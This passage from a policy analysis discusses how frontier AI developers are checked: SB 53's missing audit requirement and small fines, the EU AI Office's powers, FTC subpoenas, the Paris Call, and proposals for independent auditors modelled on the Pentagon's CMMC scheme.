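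SB 53 does not require audits; legislators removed a provision for annual audits starting in 2030 before they passed the bill. Developers must explain how they use outside assessors and report how much those assessors helped evaluate a new model, but they may report that none were involved. The attorney general can investigate if something looks wrong, but this will often depend on an employee speaking up. The law's special protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, but unlike the False Claims Act, the law doesn't offer them a share of the penalty.

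The penalties are also small for these companies. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If delaying a release would cost the company $10 million (an invented figure), a single $1 million fine would cost it less than the delay, even if detection were certain. Several violations would cost more, and the damage to the company's reputation might exceed the fine.

The EU's rules come closest to an audit. Developers that sign the code send the AI Office their framework and a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, but the public may see only a summary. Under the AI Act, the office can demand more documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request risks the fine in the table. The Commission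 has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The code also requires developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate such models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but the companies with the least familiar models may be able to use it most easily to justify skipping the evaluation.

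### Deception law and the Paris Call

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even if no AI law required the companies to say anything. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It then demanded testimony as well, according to Axios (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

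A subpoena lets the agency obtain internal records without the developer's consent, though it is not a finding that either company deceived anyone. Investigators could then compare a public claim about a safeguard with what employees knew when the company made it. That would be an audit in the full sense, but it would happen only after the agency became suspicious.

Companies can reduce their exposure to deception law by making fewer safety claims, which weakens the law as a check on those claims. A candid 100-page report gives investigators far more to test than a single paragraph does. If the FTC punished honest errors in detailed reports, it could discourage the disclosure that outsiders depend on. Laws like SB 53 limit this problem by requiring developers to report.

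The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, carries no such threat. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. A breach would be hard to prove, because a company that refuses a test can reply that testing was not appropriate.

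### Proposals for independent auditors

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an outsider assess whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance, but list leaks, extra costs and damage to the developer's reputation as risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors also verify the developer's other safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. Their four levels of assurance range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deception.

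The wider audit has a clear advantage when a company's framework is poor, because a company that promises little can easily pass a compliance review. However, auditors need an agreed standard to judge a company against. The Pentagon had 110 written requirements for contractors, many as concrete as locking a screen after a period of inactivity, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to measure the risks that matter most.

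An auditor's independence depends largely on who hires it. Under CMMC, contractors choose and pay their assessment firm, so a firm known for strictness may lose customers to a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Auditors would then not have to please the company to earn their fee, although those hoping to work for a developer later might still be lenient.

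Accreditation alone does not guarantee careful work. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed 16 financial audits of defence contractors by private firms and found that 11 broke professional standards. In eight, the auditors lacked enough evidence for their conclusions. The office had selected audits that questioned few costs, so the typical audit was probably better. The result still shows why someone should occasionally repeat an auditor's work.

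Auditors also need deep access, which creates a security risk. Someone who knows how to get around a model's weapons safeguards, or can copy its weights, is an attractive target for spies. The Pentagon faced a similar problem because assessors learn where a contractor's network is weak. It required assessment firms to pass a level 2 assessment by government staff before they could assess others. That is a sensible precaution for AI auditors too, but it slows recruitment. In December 2025, 14 firms hoping to do CMMC assessments were waiting for their government assessment, and another 14 had passed but lacked authorisation.

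Outsiders can still examine evidence that a company keeps from the public. The EU's approach gives a regulator the full report and the public a shorter one. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the removed details were dangerous or only embarrassing.

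Cost is the least convincing objection to heavier checking of large AI developers. A $117,768 assessment could drive a small machine shop out of defence work, but an audit costing a hundred times as much would take about 2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that California counts as a large developer. Smaller developers could face the same problem as the machine shop, which is a reason to set a revenue threshold, as California does.

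The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money. An AI auditor must understand the most advanced models and have no financial ties to the companies that build them, but those companies want to hire the same people. If a law required audits before there were enough auditors, regulators would have to delay releases, grant waivers or accept superficial work. Phasing in the requirement, starting with the few largest developers, would reduce the number of auditors needed at first. The Pentagon planned to phase in its scheme over three years but suspended it before the second phase.

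Audits also go out of date. CMMC still uses a version of the security standard that the government's standards agency replaced in May 2024, and officials expected that updating the training and exams could take up to a year. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has criticised the scheme for focusing on single points in time. A three-year certificate would be of little use for an AI developer that releases several models a year, so an auditor would have to state which models and safeguards the findings covered and check again when the company changed them.
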